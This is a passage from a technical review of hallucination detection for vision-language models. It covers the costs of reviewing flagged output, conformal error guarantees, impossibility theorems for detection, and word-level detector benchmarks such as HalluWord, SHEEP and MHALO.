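If b = 0.6, radiologists working alone miss 20 of the 50 errors. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 flags 40 errors, and if f = 0.9, the radiologists miss 4 of them. If they relax on unflagged drafts and catch only 30% of the other 10 errors (u = 0.3), they miss 7 more, for a total of 11, well below 20. If the sensitivity is instead 0.5 and the radiologists stop checking unflagged drafts (u = 0), they miss an average of 2.5 of the 25 flagged errors and all 25 of the others. The total is then 27.5, more than the 20 they would miss without the detector.

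Flags do harm when *sf* + (1 − *s*)*u* is less than *b*. If radiologists ignore unflagged drafts (*u* = 0), the detector still reduces errors as long as *s* exceeds *b*/*f*, which is 0.67 in this example. Below that sensitivity, they must catch some of the unflagged errors for the detector to break even. At *s* = 0.5, they must catch 30% of them.

An *f* of 0.9 may also be optimistic when seven in ten flags are false. If *f* falls to 0.7, 22 errors remain even with a sensitivity of 0.8 and u = 0. False flags can also create errors. If radiologists delete a correct finding from one in ten of the 95 falsely flagged drafts, they introduce about as many errors as the detector prevented in the favorable case.

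Only experiments with readers can supply *f*, *u* and *b*. The errors a detector misses may also be the hardest for people to spot, so a low *u* is evidence of automation bias only if readers without a detector catch more of those same errors.

### When a review is worth its cost

Radiologists check everything in that example. Many operators want a detector precisely so that they can check less. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *H* the cost of the harm if a wrong answer gets through, and *R* the cost of a review. Releasing the answer has an expected cost of p × H. Reviewing it costs *R*, assuming that the reviewer catches any error. The operator should therefore send the answer for review when

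pH > R, or equivalently p > R/H

If reviewers catch only a share *r* of errors, the threshold rises to R/(rH), because each review buys less.

Suppose the hospital counts one harmful error in a released report as equal to 50 reviews. It should then review any draft whose error probability is above 2%. Flagged drafts have an error probability of 30% and unflagged ones 1.2%, so the hospital should review the flagged drafts and release the rest. The total loss, measured in reviews, is 635, made up of 135 for checking the flagged drafts and 500 for the 10 errors that get through. Reviewing everything would bring the total to 1,000, and releasing everything would bring it to 2,500.

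If an error is as bad as 100 reviews, the threshold is 1%. Even unflagged drafts exceed it, so the hospital should review every draft. If an error is only as bad as three reviews, it should review none. This detector changes the decision only when an error is between about 3.4 and 86.5 times as bad as a review. For the gravest harms, a fairly good detector does not justify skipping review, though it may help reviewers decide where to look first.

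When a blind user asks an app about a medicine box, no reviewer checks the answer. The app can only answer or withhold, and withholding a correct answer loses its value, *V*. The app should withhold when the expected harm of answering, *pH*, exceeds the expected value, (1 − *p*)*V*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *V*/(*V* + *H*). If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the app should withhold at any risk of error above 1%. For the color of a shirt, where harm and value might be equal, the threshold is 50%. An app that uses one threshold for all questions will therefore withhold too often on some and too rarely on others.

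All these rules compare *p* with a number, so they need probabilities, which most detector scores are not. A semantic entropy of 0.61 nats can't be read as a risk until somebody counts how often answers with that score are wrong. AUROC doesn't measure that risk, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves AUROC unchanged but moves many answers below the review threshold. If answers with a stated risk of 1% are in fact wrong 5% of the time, the hospital releases them at an expected loss equivalent to 2.5 reviews per answer, when checking each answer would have taken only one review.

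Researchers often measure the mismatch by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an extremely overconfident model to state its confidence cut this error from 0.310 to 0.034. The remaining average gap of 3.4 percentage points is still wider than the whole range of probabilities below a 2% threshold. Calibration was also harder for single sentences than for whole reports, and an operator needs sentence-level scores to flag particular findings.

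Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of drafts, and a flagged draft has a 30% chance of containing a hallucination. If a new model hallucinates in 20% of drafts, that chance rises to 67%, even if the detector's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

### Selective answering

A system answers selectively if it responds only when its estimated risk of error is below a threshold. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of claims it asserts, and its risk, the share of asserted claims that are wrong. If the hospital releases only unflagged drafts, coverage is 86.5% and risk is 1.2%. A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk.

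Even with a reasonably good detection score, a system can have to withhold most of its claims to limit risk. Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,440 claims that an object was present in a photograph, half of them false. They scored each claim by how much its probability fell when a blank image replaced the photograph, and this score had an AUROC of 0.84. To keep risk at 5%, the system could assert only 18% of the claims, and at 20% risk it could assert 40%. The test is harsh, since risk starts at 50% with no filtering.

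An operator might try several thresholds on labelled examples and keep the most permissive one that meets the limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that classical thresholds of this kind do not generally control the error rate among accepted answers. The selection favors thresholds whose error rates happened to be low on the sample. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a comparison method with an empirical threshold exceeded its limit in 47% to 55% of 300 random splits of the data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out examples, and explicitly claims no guarantee.

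A guarantee on the error rate must allow for luck in the test sample, so a stricter guarantee requires more data. If an operator fixes one threshold in advance and finds no errors among *n* accepted answers, the true error rate is below 1 − 0.1^(1/n) with 90% confidence. Supporting a limit of 5% therefore takes 45 accepted answers with no errors, a limit of 1% takes 230, and a limit of 0.1% takes about 2,300. These numbers count only accepted answers, so testing a system that abstains on most questions takes many more labelled examples.

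### How conformal methods set a threshold

Conformal methods use labelled examples to set the threshold so that a specified error rate stays under a limit, without assuming anything about how the model works. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied one to image descriptions in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*. Their software splits a description into claims, scores how well supported each one seems, removes those that score below the threshold, and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

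The software sets that threshold using *n* labelled images. For each image, it finds the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true. It then sorts these *n* values in ascending order and picks the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 images and α = 10%, it picks the 90th value.

The proof uses the fact that a new image also has a lowest safe threshold, although nobody knows it because nobody has labelled the image's claims. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the 90th value is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the filtered answer contains no false claim. The argument does not require good scores. If the scores are useless, the limit still holds because the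 filter removes nearly everything.

An empty answer counts as error-free under this rule. Li and colleagues used 400 photographs to set the threshold and 100 to test it. Without a filter, 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained at least one error. The filter reduced this to about the 10% limit and removed 95% of the false claims. But *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports that, in the same setting, the filter left 57% of responses with no claims and that only 34% of the claims it removed were false.

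Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried to lose less by using a better score. Li and colleagues had used CLIP, a separate model that rates how well a text matches an image. *IntroConformal* instead puts each claim back to the VLM that made it, with the image and the question whether the statement is true, and computes

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

On claims by LLaVA-1.5 about ordinary photographs, this score had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.63 for CLIP.

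Their limit also applies to a different quantity, the share of false claims among those each answer keeps, averaged over answers. For each candidate threshold, the software measures this average on the labelled images and adds a margin of √[ln(1/δ) / 2n], where n is the number of images and δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. With 400 images and δ = 10%, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so the measured average must be at most 4.6% to meet a target of 10%. But the software tries up to 20,000 thresholds, and some could pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the guaranteed limit from 10% to 17%.

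The table gives the results for five VLMs on 100 test photographs.

| Model | False claims among those kept | Answers left empty | False claims removed | Removed claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.4% | 25% | 97% | 41% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.5% | 23% | 95% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 3.7% | 13% | 94% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.5% | 0% | 85% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.6% | 0% | 79% | 12% |

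All five models stayed well inside the limit, and the better score preserved far more answers than CLIP did. The last column shows the base-rate problem again. Qwen3-VL makes few false claims, so nearly nine in ten of the claims the filter removed from its answers were true. The problem is more severe in Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4o mini, where the filter caught 85% of the false claims but had an F1 of 10%, which implies that only about one in twenty removed claims was false.

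Photographs of everyday scenes are also easier than scanned invoices, where the model has to read numbers much as it would on a medicine box. On the invoices, the method left 40% of LLaVA-1.5's answers and 53% of Phi-3.5-Vision's answers empty.

Xu and colleagues tried to make their system abstain less often. When a claim's score is borderline, the system examines enlarged crops of the image and keeps the highest score. This can only raise scores, for false claims as well as true ones. When they applied the old threshold to the new scores, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 splits. The guarantee held again once they set the threshold using the new scores. They then had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,563 images and took one claim from each description; 20.6% of these claims were hallucinations. At a 10% error limit, the system could assert 34% of the claims, compared with 24% without the crops,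 but at a 5% limit it could assert none.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. In practice, future images, questions and model behavior must resemble those in the labelled set. An app calibrated on sharp photographs loses its guarantee when users send blurred ones, and tests of detectors on unfamiliar data show that such changes matter. Atabuzzaman and colleagues add that any update to the model requires a new calibration, including unannounced updates to a model accessed through an API. Someone could also violate the assumption by crafting images that push the model towards "Yes".

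Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to an average. Suppose 80% of an app's questions concern ordinary scenes and 20% concern medicine labels. Error rates of 5% on the scenes and 30% on the labels average exactly 10%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may differ between groups of patients under a single overall limit. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) notes that a conformal limit does not ensure that a particular prediction is reliable. An operator who can name the risky groups in advance can calibrate on each separately, but must label enough examples for every group.

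The guarantee also covers only what the labels count as errors. Atabuzzaman and colleagues took many of their labels from GPT-5.4, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of 372. Random labelling mistakes seem fairly harmless to safety. When the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, the method became more cautious, and the share of empty answers rose from 25% to 77%. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the labelling model accepts the VLM's misread doses as correct, the software will choose a lenient threshold and report that the limit holds.

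*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests calibration on imperfect labels in radiology. A medical VLM, MedGemma, wrote ten candidate reports for each of 97 chest X-ray studies. Two radiologists judged all 970 reports against the images, counting only errors in findings relevant to the patient, and found 39.4% acceptable. The conformal methods in this study select a set of candidate reports that should contain at least one acceptable report with a chosen probability; they do not filter claims.

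Earlier work had used CheXbert to define "acceptable". This software extracts the findings from a report and compares them with those in the original. Its scores did not correlate positively with the radiologists' judgements. One reason is that the original reports were unreliable, since the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97. Another is that CheXbert counts a missed collapsed lung as one error, the same as an invented minor bone change.

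Kontogeorgis and colleagues then calibrated on CheXbert's labels for 196 other studies, with a target of 70%, and checked the result against the radiologists. One method reached 67% to 68% with sets of about five reports. Another reached 75% to 76% but needed nearly all ten. The first method's shortfall is small enough to be chance in a single test on 97 studies. Set size is the larger practical problem, because a radiologist who is given ten reports and told that one is probably acceptable still has to find it. Calibrating on the radiologists' own labels did not solve this, as the only configuration that worked on every random split needed 8.6 reports on average. No choice of threshold can compensate when most of a model's reports are unacceptable.

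### Detection from correct examples alone

The argument so far has relied on labels, and a theorem explains why. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied whether a detector could learn to recognize hallucinations from true statements alone. They model this as a game over all possible statements. A "language" is any set of these statements, and each language represents one way the world might be, containing exactly the statements that would be true in that world. The detector has a numbered list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and can look up whether a given statement belongs to a given language on the list.

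An adversary secretly picks one language, *K*, from the list as the truth. It also picks *G*, the set of statements that a language model produces. The model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. At each step, the adversary reveals one true statement, in any order and with repeats allowed, but it must eventually reveal every true statement. The detector may check whether finitely many statements are in *G*, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some finite step onwards, whether or not anyone knows when that step has come.

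Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with numbers in place of statements. The language L₁ contains all whole numbers, L₂ the multiples of 2, L₃ the multiples of 3, and so on. If the true language is L₂, a model that outputs multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, while one that outputs multiples of 3 does. A detector can succeed on this list, contrary to what Karbasi and colleagues say, because the smallest number in each language identifies it. A detector that guesses the language from the smallest number revealed so far will eventually settle on the true one.

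No detector can succeed on a slightly different list. The candidates are now {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. They could represent genuine serial numbers, which either stop somewhere or continue without end. Suppose the model outputs every positive whole number, so that it hallucinates only if the genuine ones stop. The adversary reveals 1 repeatedly until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which a successful detector must eventually do because the truth might be {1}. The adversary then reveals 2 repeatedly until the detector makes that guess again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so all of them are genuine. The model therefore never hallucinated, but the detector guessed infinitely often that it did.

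True examples never rule out a language that is too large. If the genuine numbers stop at 1,000, a learner who sees only genuine numbers can never tell that 1,001 is false. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can still name the true language, a task called language identification. Every language on the list must have a "tell-tale", which is a finite set of its statements. Any smaller language on the list that lies wholly inside it must lack at least one of those statements. In the list of multiples, the tell-tale of Lᵢ is the number *i*. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale in the serial-number list, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside some {1, …, n}.

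The main theorem is that hallucination detection is possible for exactly those lists on which language identification is possible. One direction is easy to prove. A detector that can identify the truth can compare the model's output with it, checking more statements at each step, and will eventually find a false statement if there is one.

The other direction turns a detector into an identifier. At step *t*, the identifier takes the first *t* languages on the list and drops any that lack a statement already revealed as true. It then runs the detector on each remaining language, treating that language as a language model's output. If the language contains false statements, the detector eventually reports hallucination. The identifier outputs the first language that passes both checks, and after finitely many steps this is always the true language. Since identification fails on many simple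 lists, detection fails on them too.

Detection becomes possible for every list if the adversary must go through all the statements in the domain and label each as true or false. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as the model's output contains a statement labelled false, and otherwise reports none. If the model hallucinates, the detector finds the false statement after finitely many steps, and it never reports a hallucination for a model that doesn't. In the serial-number example, the label "false" on 1,001 is enough to decide whether the model hallucinates.

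### What the idealized model leaves out

Karbasi and colleagues take the theorem as support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled, and the probes and conformal methods above need such labels. But the strategy that succeeds with labels only checks for exact false statements that have already been labelled, and it does not generalize to others. For example, no labelled list will contain the claim that "8mg" is printed on the medicine box in a new photograph. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels would be enough and what happens when some are wrong.

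*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single wrong example can matter for identification. Suppose all statements but one are true, and the learner must find the false one. If the examples presented as true may include one error, an adversary can present every statement, and the learner can't tell which is false. Pairs of one true and one false statement solve this case, even without labels, because the false statement appears in every correct pair. In other cases, pairs work less well than true examples.

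The game has no images or prompts, allows unlimited computing time, and divides statements cleanly into true and false. The unlimited computing time and clean division make detection easier than in practice, but other features make it harder. Karbasi and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that such simplifications favor the detector, and it does not follow that practice can only be harder. In the game, the detector must succeed for every possible truth on the list and every order of examples, and a single false statement among infinitely many counts the same as constant fabrication. The detector must also infer the truth from a stream of examples, because it has no access to what the statements describe. In practice, an external verifier with a working text-recognition tool can read "6mg" off the label.

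An operator such as the hospital already assumes that its model sometimes hallucinates, and wants to know how often and in which drafts. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a version of the game that is closer to this problem, in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some level, but they do not solve it.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies the related problem of producing new true statements, and lets a generator keep making errors forever if their long-run share is at most β. For every β above zero, the paper constructs a collection of languages on which some generator achieves that rate and none achieves a lower one. These collections are all uncountable, meaning that their languages cannot be put in a numbered list. For any collection that can be listed this way, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan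 had already proved that a generator can eventually stop making errors. Generation is easier than detection in this respect because a generator can keep to statements that would be true under every remaining possibility, while a detector has to judge whatever the model produces.

### Whether hallucination can be eliminated

Other theorems concern the model itself. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) summarizes the broadest, an argument from computability that no computable model can match every computable "ground truth" on every question. If we number all the models, we can construct a world in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The argument does not establish how often models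 are wrong, and the questions it uses need not be ones that anybody would ask.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a statistical result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala that a model with calibrated probabilities must hallucinate at a rate no smaller than the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) places hallucinations within a general theory of errors that does not depend on the transformer design or on next-word prediction. These arguments fit facts that a model has to recall from training, such as a particular researcher's birthday, which is one of the 2025 paper's examples. They apply less directly to text that the model only has to read from a photograph, such as the dose on a medicine box. Karpowicz also cites work by Suzuki and colleagues,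 who conclude that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible.

Karpowicz's theorems describe a trade-off inside the model. He treats its components as holding partial knowledge and competing to shape the answer. He proves that when they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can at once report their knowledge truthfully, add no unearned confidence, involve every relevant component and give the best available answer. The result depends on how one divides the model into components and accounts for their contributions. Karpowicz says that it is not "a proof that every model or every query must fail", and that the excess confidence it describes can accompany a correct answer.

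His distinction between truth and support is more useful for detection. It resembles the distinction between factuality and faithfulness. In the worst case, no signal inside a model can certify that an answer is true, but in some settings a checker can certify that the answer stays within a given body of accepted evidence.

These results are compatible with a conformal guarantee, because a conformal limit permits some errors and the system can meet it by declining to answer. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates. The impossibility theorems do rule out a general guarantee that a model will answer every question and never be wrong, or that a detector that learns only from true statements will always end up right. A hospital can choose between reviewing 135 drafts and reviewing 1,000 without either guarantee, but it needs error rates measured on its own images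 and a limit on those rates that it is willing to defend.

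## Benchmark tests of detectors

Operators who have not yet measured a detector on their own images can start from published benchmarks. A detector benchmark is a collection of answers with the hallucinations already marked, so anyone can run a detector on it and count the hits, misses and false flags. HalluWord, SHEEP and MHALO all mark errors down to the word or character. They differ in where the errors came from, who marked them and how the scoring works, and all three affect a detector's score.

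### Unedited answers from six models

HalluWord, which Shi and colleagues released in November 2026, has the largest test set of the three. Its questions come from five existing datasets, and half of them concern AI-generated images. In the test set, 57% of the answers contain a hallucination, compared with 41% of the training answers collected with it.

The main comparison holds out one VLM, Qwen3.5-4B, whose labelled answers the detectors could not learn from. OmniDetect is Shi and colleagues' own detector.

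| Detector | Average F1 on the five familiar models | F1 on the held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood (NLL) | 26% | 23% |
| Best probes, one trained for each model | 58% | not applicable |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, prompted | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, prompted | 70.5% | 66% |
| OmniDetect (Qwen3.8-27B, fine-tuned) | 70.1% | 65% |

Token likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.70, so it carries some information, but even on the model where it worked best, only about one in four of its flags was correct. Probes did much better, and the strongest general-purpose VLMs did better still when asked to list the wrong words. HalluScope-8B, a VLM built to diagnose hallucinations, averaged only 42% on this task. Fine-tuning on labelled answers raised Qwen3.8-27B, which an operator can run privately, from 58% to 70%, level with GPT-6.1-sol.

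Unfamiliarity probably accounts for less than half of OmniDetect's drop on the held-out model. OmniDetect lost 5.6 points, while GPT-6.1-sol, which Shi and colleagues had not trained on any of the six models' answers, lost 4.7. The held-out model's errors seem to be either harder for any detector to find or rarer.

OmniDetect's published scores imply that it flags about 63 of every 1,000 words from the held-out model. About 43 of these flags are correct, and the detector misses 28 of the 71 hallucinated words. An unflagged word is therefore hallucinated about 3% of the time, compared with 7% for a word that no detector has screened. That is a real improvement, but an operator could not describe the unflagged text as verified.

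### Why scores fall on better models

Every detector in the comparison scored highest on LLaVA-1.5, the VLM that hallucinates most. Even with the same sensitivity and specificity, a detector would have a lower F1 on the other models because they hallucinate less often. The published figures allow an estimate of this drop. On LLaVA-1.5's answers, where 15.6% of the words are hallucinated, OmniDetect has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 96.5%. If it kept both rates on GLM-4.6V-Flash, where 6.4% of the words are hallucinated, it would find about 50 of the 64 hallucinated words in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 32 others, for an F1 of about 68%.

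The table shows this calculation for every model. It also gives the share of words that OmniDetect flagged, derived from its F1 and sensitivity.

| Answers from | Hallucinated words | Actual F1 | F1 if only the error rate differed | Actual sensitivity | Words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.6% | 79% | 79% | 77% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 10.0% | 69% | 74% | 67% | 9.4% |
| InternVL2-4B | 8.0% | 70% | 71% | 70% | 8.0% |
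| Qwen3.5-4B (held out) | 7.1% | 65% | 70% | 61% | 6.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 6.7% | 68% | 69% | 65% | 6.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 6.4% | 64% | 68% | 60% | 5.5% |

OmniDetect scores 14 points lower on GLM-4.6V-Flash than on LLaVA-1.5. About 11 of those points are due to GLM-4.6V-Flash making fewer errors, and the rest to weaker detection. At the shared threshold, OmniDetect catches 77% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated words but only 60% of GLM-4.6V-Flash's.

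The flag counts put all six VLMs in the right order, so this difference would not have misled a developer comparing them. Sensitivity happened to be lowest on the model with the fewest errors, which exaggerated the gap between the best and worst models rather than reversing it. But Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B differ by only about 0.2 percentage points in the share of words flagged, and another set of questions could easily reverse their order.

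### Moving a probe between models

Replacing a VLM normally means training a new probe. Shi and colleagues' OmniProbe avoids this with a linear map that converts the new model's internal states into the form the old probe takes as input. Fitting the map requires answers from the new model but no labels.

A probe trained on LLaVA-1.5 had F1 scores of 42% to 56% on the other five models. Four of those models also had probes trained on their own labels, and the best of these reached 54% to 58%. When a probe was trained on each of the six VLMs in turn, its average F1 on the other five was between 49% and 54%. An operator who replaces a model can therefore keep much of a probe's performance without new labels.

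The transferred probe lost the most on GLM-4.6V-Flash, where its F1 was 42%, compared with 54% for a probe of the same design trained on that model's labels. AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.90 against 0.91. One reason for the drop in F1 is that Shi and colleagues kept the threshold chosen for LLaVA-1.5, which makes errors more than twice as often. Only about 31% of the transferred probe's flags on GLM-4.6V-Flash were correct. A new threshold would not recover the whole loss, because average precision, which measures the share of correct flags across all thresholds, also fell from 46% to 36%.

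### Which errors detectors find

Detectors did best on questions about reading text and counting. OmniDetect's F1, averaged over the six VLMs, was 81% on text and 80% on counting, but 59% on size and 60% on shape. Answers to counting questions are often a single number, so errors are easy to locate. Short answers may also have a higher proportion of wrong words, which would by itself raise F1.

The result for text is encouraging for use on medicine labels. However, HalluWord's reading questions include ones about the word on a button and three letters on a dinosaur's neck, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would perform on small print on a curved, badly lit box.

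### Who marked the errors

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol against labels it had helped write. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude-5.0-opus independently marked the words they judged wrong in every answer, using the image and a reference answer. The two models marked exactly the same words in 83% of answers, and Shi and colleagues kept those labels. People reviewed the disputed parts of the other 17%.

This review can correct mistakes that only one of the models made, but not mistakes that both made, because nobody looked at those. A detector therefore loses points when it correctly flags an error that both models missed. People also audited 300 answers in which the two models' marks overlapped, and found five of the questions unsuitable for word-level labels. The audit did not cover answers that both models had wrongly labelled error-free.

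Helping to write the labels probably gave GPT-6.1-sol only a small advantage over other detectors. When tested as a detector, it had no reference answer and often disagreed with those labels. Gemini-3.8-Flash took no part in the labelling and scored only about one point lower. OmniDetect learned from labels produced the same way, so its 70% score measures agreement with the judgement of two AI models, corrected by humans where the models differed.

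Alternatively, people can annotate all the answers. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) describes SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Each language had 12 annotators, mostly European university students, and at least three of them marked each answer. They were asked to mark the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the answer correct, and to give it a label such as "invention" or "miscounting".

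The annotators often disagreed. On randomly chosen model answers, their agreement about whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% of the time. In one French answer, which says that a black sheep is grazing, one annotator marked four separate phrases, another marked two long passages, and the third marked the entire answer.

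Disagreement between annotators limits how well any detector can score. The overlap between two annotators is the number of characters both marked, divided by the number at least one marked. It averaged 0.42 on model answers that Mickus and colleagues had preselected as likely to contain varied errors. A detector that perfectly reproduced one annotator's marks would therefore score only about 0.42 against another's.

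### Errors written by people

SHEEP also contains 1,600 answers with errors that people invented. Mickus and colleagues give two reasons for including them. Benchmarks built from model answers become dated as new models replace old ones, and a detector may do well on them by learning patterns specific to particular models. Random sampling also yields few examples of rare errors, whereas a writer can produce as many miscounts as needed.

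Members of the research team wrote 100 answers in each of four languages. They imitated the style of language models and put one kind of error in each answer. A reader had to be able to spot the error from the image alone. Software translated each answer into the other three languages, and people corrected the translations.

Annotators agreed more about these answers, giving the same verdict on about 78% of paired judgements. Detectors that did better on the made-up errors also tended to do better on real ones. Mickus and colleagues had ten VLMs label the errors in each language, then correlated the VLMs' F1 scores on human-written answers with their scores on answers from each of five models. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, at least as high as most of the correlations between scores on different models' answers.

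Another of their experiments supports the worry about dependence on particular models. They adapted HalluShift++, a detector that reads internal states, to use the internal states of the VLM LLaVA-NeXT. F1 fell by about one percentage point when they chose the detector's threshold on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers, but rose by about four to eight points when they chose it on human-written answers or on answers from any of the other four models.

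### The SHROOM-Visions competition

SHEEP was the basis for a competition in 2026. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams made 623 submissions, which the organizers tested on 4,898 answers with hidden labels. Each system estimated the probability that each character in an answer belonged to a hallucination.

The organizers used two main measures of how well systems located errors. Character correlation measures how closely a system's ranking of characters by probability of error matches their ranking by the share of annotators who marked them, with 1 being a perfect match. Span overlap compares the characters the system marked with those that any annotator marked. The best average scores across the four languages were 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for overlap. These scores look less poor given how much the annotators differed. Their overlap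 with each other was 0.42, although this is not directly comparable with the systems' scores because the competition pooled the annotators' marks.

Both measures also give a system full points for an answer when neither it nor the annotators marked anything, because neither formula works without marks to compare. Annotators left 15.5% of the English answers and 25.5% of the Chinese answers unmarked, and a baseline that never marks anything scored 0.155 in English and 0.255 in Chinese. The higher scores in Chinese may therefore come partly from the larger share of unmarked answers. One participant, Srinivas Harish, submitted a critique of the scoring instead of a system.

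The effect is largest on randomly chosen model answers, which contain the fewest errors. On the Chinese answers in this group, marking no errors at all scored 0.48, and the best system scored only 0.61.

Two teams, L1cache and USP, entered systems that used the text but not the image. The table gives character correlations in English for these systems, as well as for the top two entries and the baseline.

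| English entry | Uses the image | Random model answers | Preselected model answers | Human-written answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT | Yes | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| vroom-vroom | Yes | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| L1cache | No | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| USP | No | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Baseline that marks nothing | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Across the four languages, the two text-only systems achieved between 62% and 75% of the best entry's correlation. In English, both beat a probe trained on the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, which received the image as input. L1cache ranked fifth out of 27 entries (including the baseline) on random model answers in English, but 21st on human-written answers.

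Part of L1cache's success comes from the scoring rule. L1cache includes a step that decides whether an answer is clean, and clean answers are common in the random sample. Its span overlap on that sample was 0.31, which ranked 18th and was barely above the 0.30 for marking nothing. But the wording of the answers must also help, because some kinds of claim are wrong more often than others and a system can learn this from labelled text. A respectable score on model answers is therefore weak evidence that a detector checked the picture, unless a text-only system does much worse on the same items.

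The human-written answers separate the two groups better, but they make the strongest systems look better than they are on models' own errors. Vroom-vroom's correlation was 0.68 on human-written answers and 0.44 on random model answers, so an operator who relied on the higher figure would overestimate its performance on models' own errors.

An answer that a system leaves unmarked may still contain errors. On average, submissions left 34.9% of answers unmarked, while annotators left 18.5% unmarked. Even if the systems had left every error-free answer unmarked, nearly half of their unmarked answers would contain something that at least one annotator considered an error. The proportion would be lower in ordinary use, because the organizers deliberately filled much of the test with errors.

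The competition is also a poor basis for choosing between leading systems. Vázquez and colleagues redrew the test items at random 25,000 times and ranked the systems each time. The 95% rank interval was 1 to 10 for TÜRKSAT, the top system in English, and 1 to 7 for the top system in Chinese. These ranks use a stricter correlation that also requires the right error label, but the top English system's interval was equally wide without that requirement.

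As in HalluWord, counting and reading errors were the easiest to find. The best F1 any English entry achieved was 60% for miscounted items and 52% for misread text, compared with 34% for wrong descriptions and 32% for invented objects. Invented objects are a standard example of hallucination, but these systems marked them less precisely than wrong numbers.

### Inserted errors

Putting errors into correct text takes less work than finding them in a model's answers, and it gives the exact location of each error. *MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of error in a benchmark of 2,155 items. One thousand come from earlier datasets in which people had labelled hallucinations in descriptions and answers. For another thousand, the researchers altered correct solutions to visual mathematics problems. They collected and labelled the remaining 155 separately, to test detectors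 on unfamiliar data.

GPT-4o had the highest average F1 of the nine general-purpose models tested, at 41%. HaloDet-4B, a much smaller model trained for the task, scored nearly 13 points higher. Cai and colleagues built its training data in much the same way as the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from learning how they inserted and marked errors. The general-purpose models are also old by now, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

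An inserted error can be easier to find than one a model makes itself, because it may contradict the correct text around it. One MHALO example gives the sum of $26 and $18 as $46, which a detector could flag without seeing the price list. But when a model misreads a price, it usually carries the mistake through the rest of the calculation, so the answer is consistent but wrong.

Shi and colleagues tested probes moved from one model to another. The probes had an average F1 of 84% to 86% on HalLoc, a dataset with inserted errors, while the same method averaged 49% to 54% on HalluWord's natural errors. The type of error may not account for the whole gap, because every VLM processed the same supplied answers in the HalLoc test but its own answers in the HalluWord test, and the datasets differ in other ways. Still, an operator should not expect a detector to score as well on a model's own mistakes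 as it does on inserted errors.

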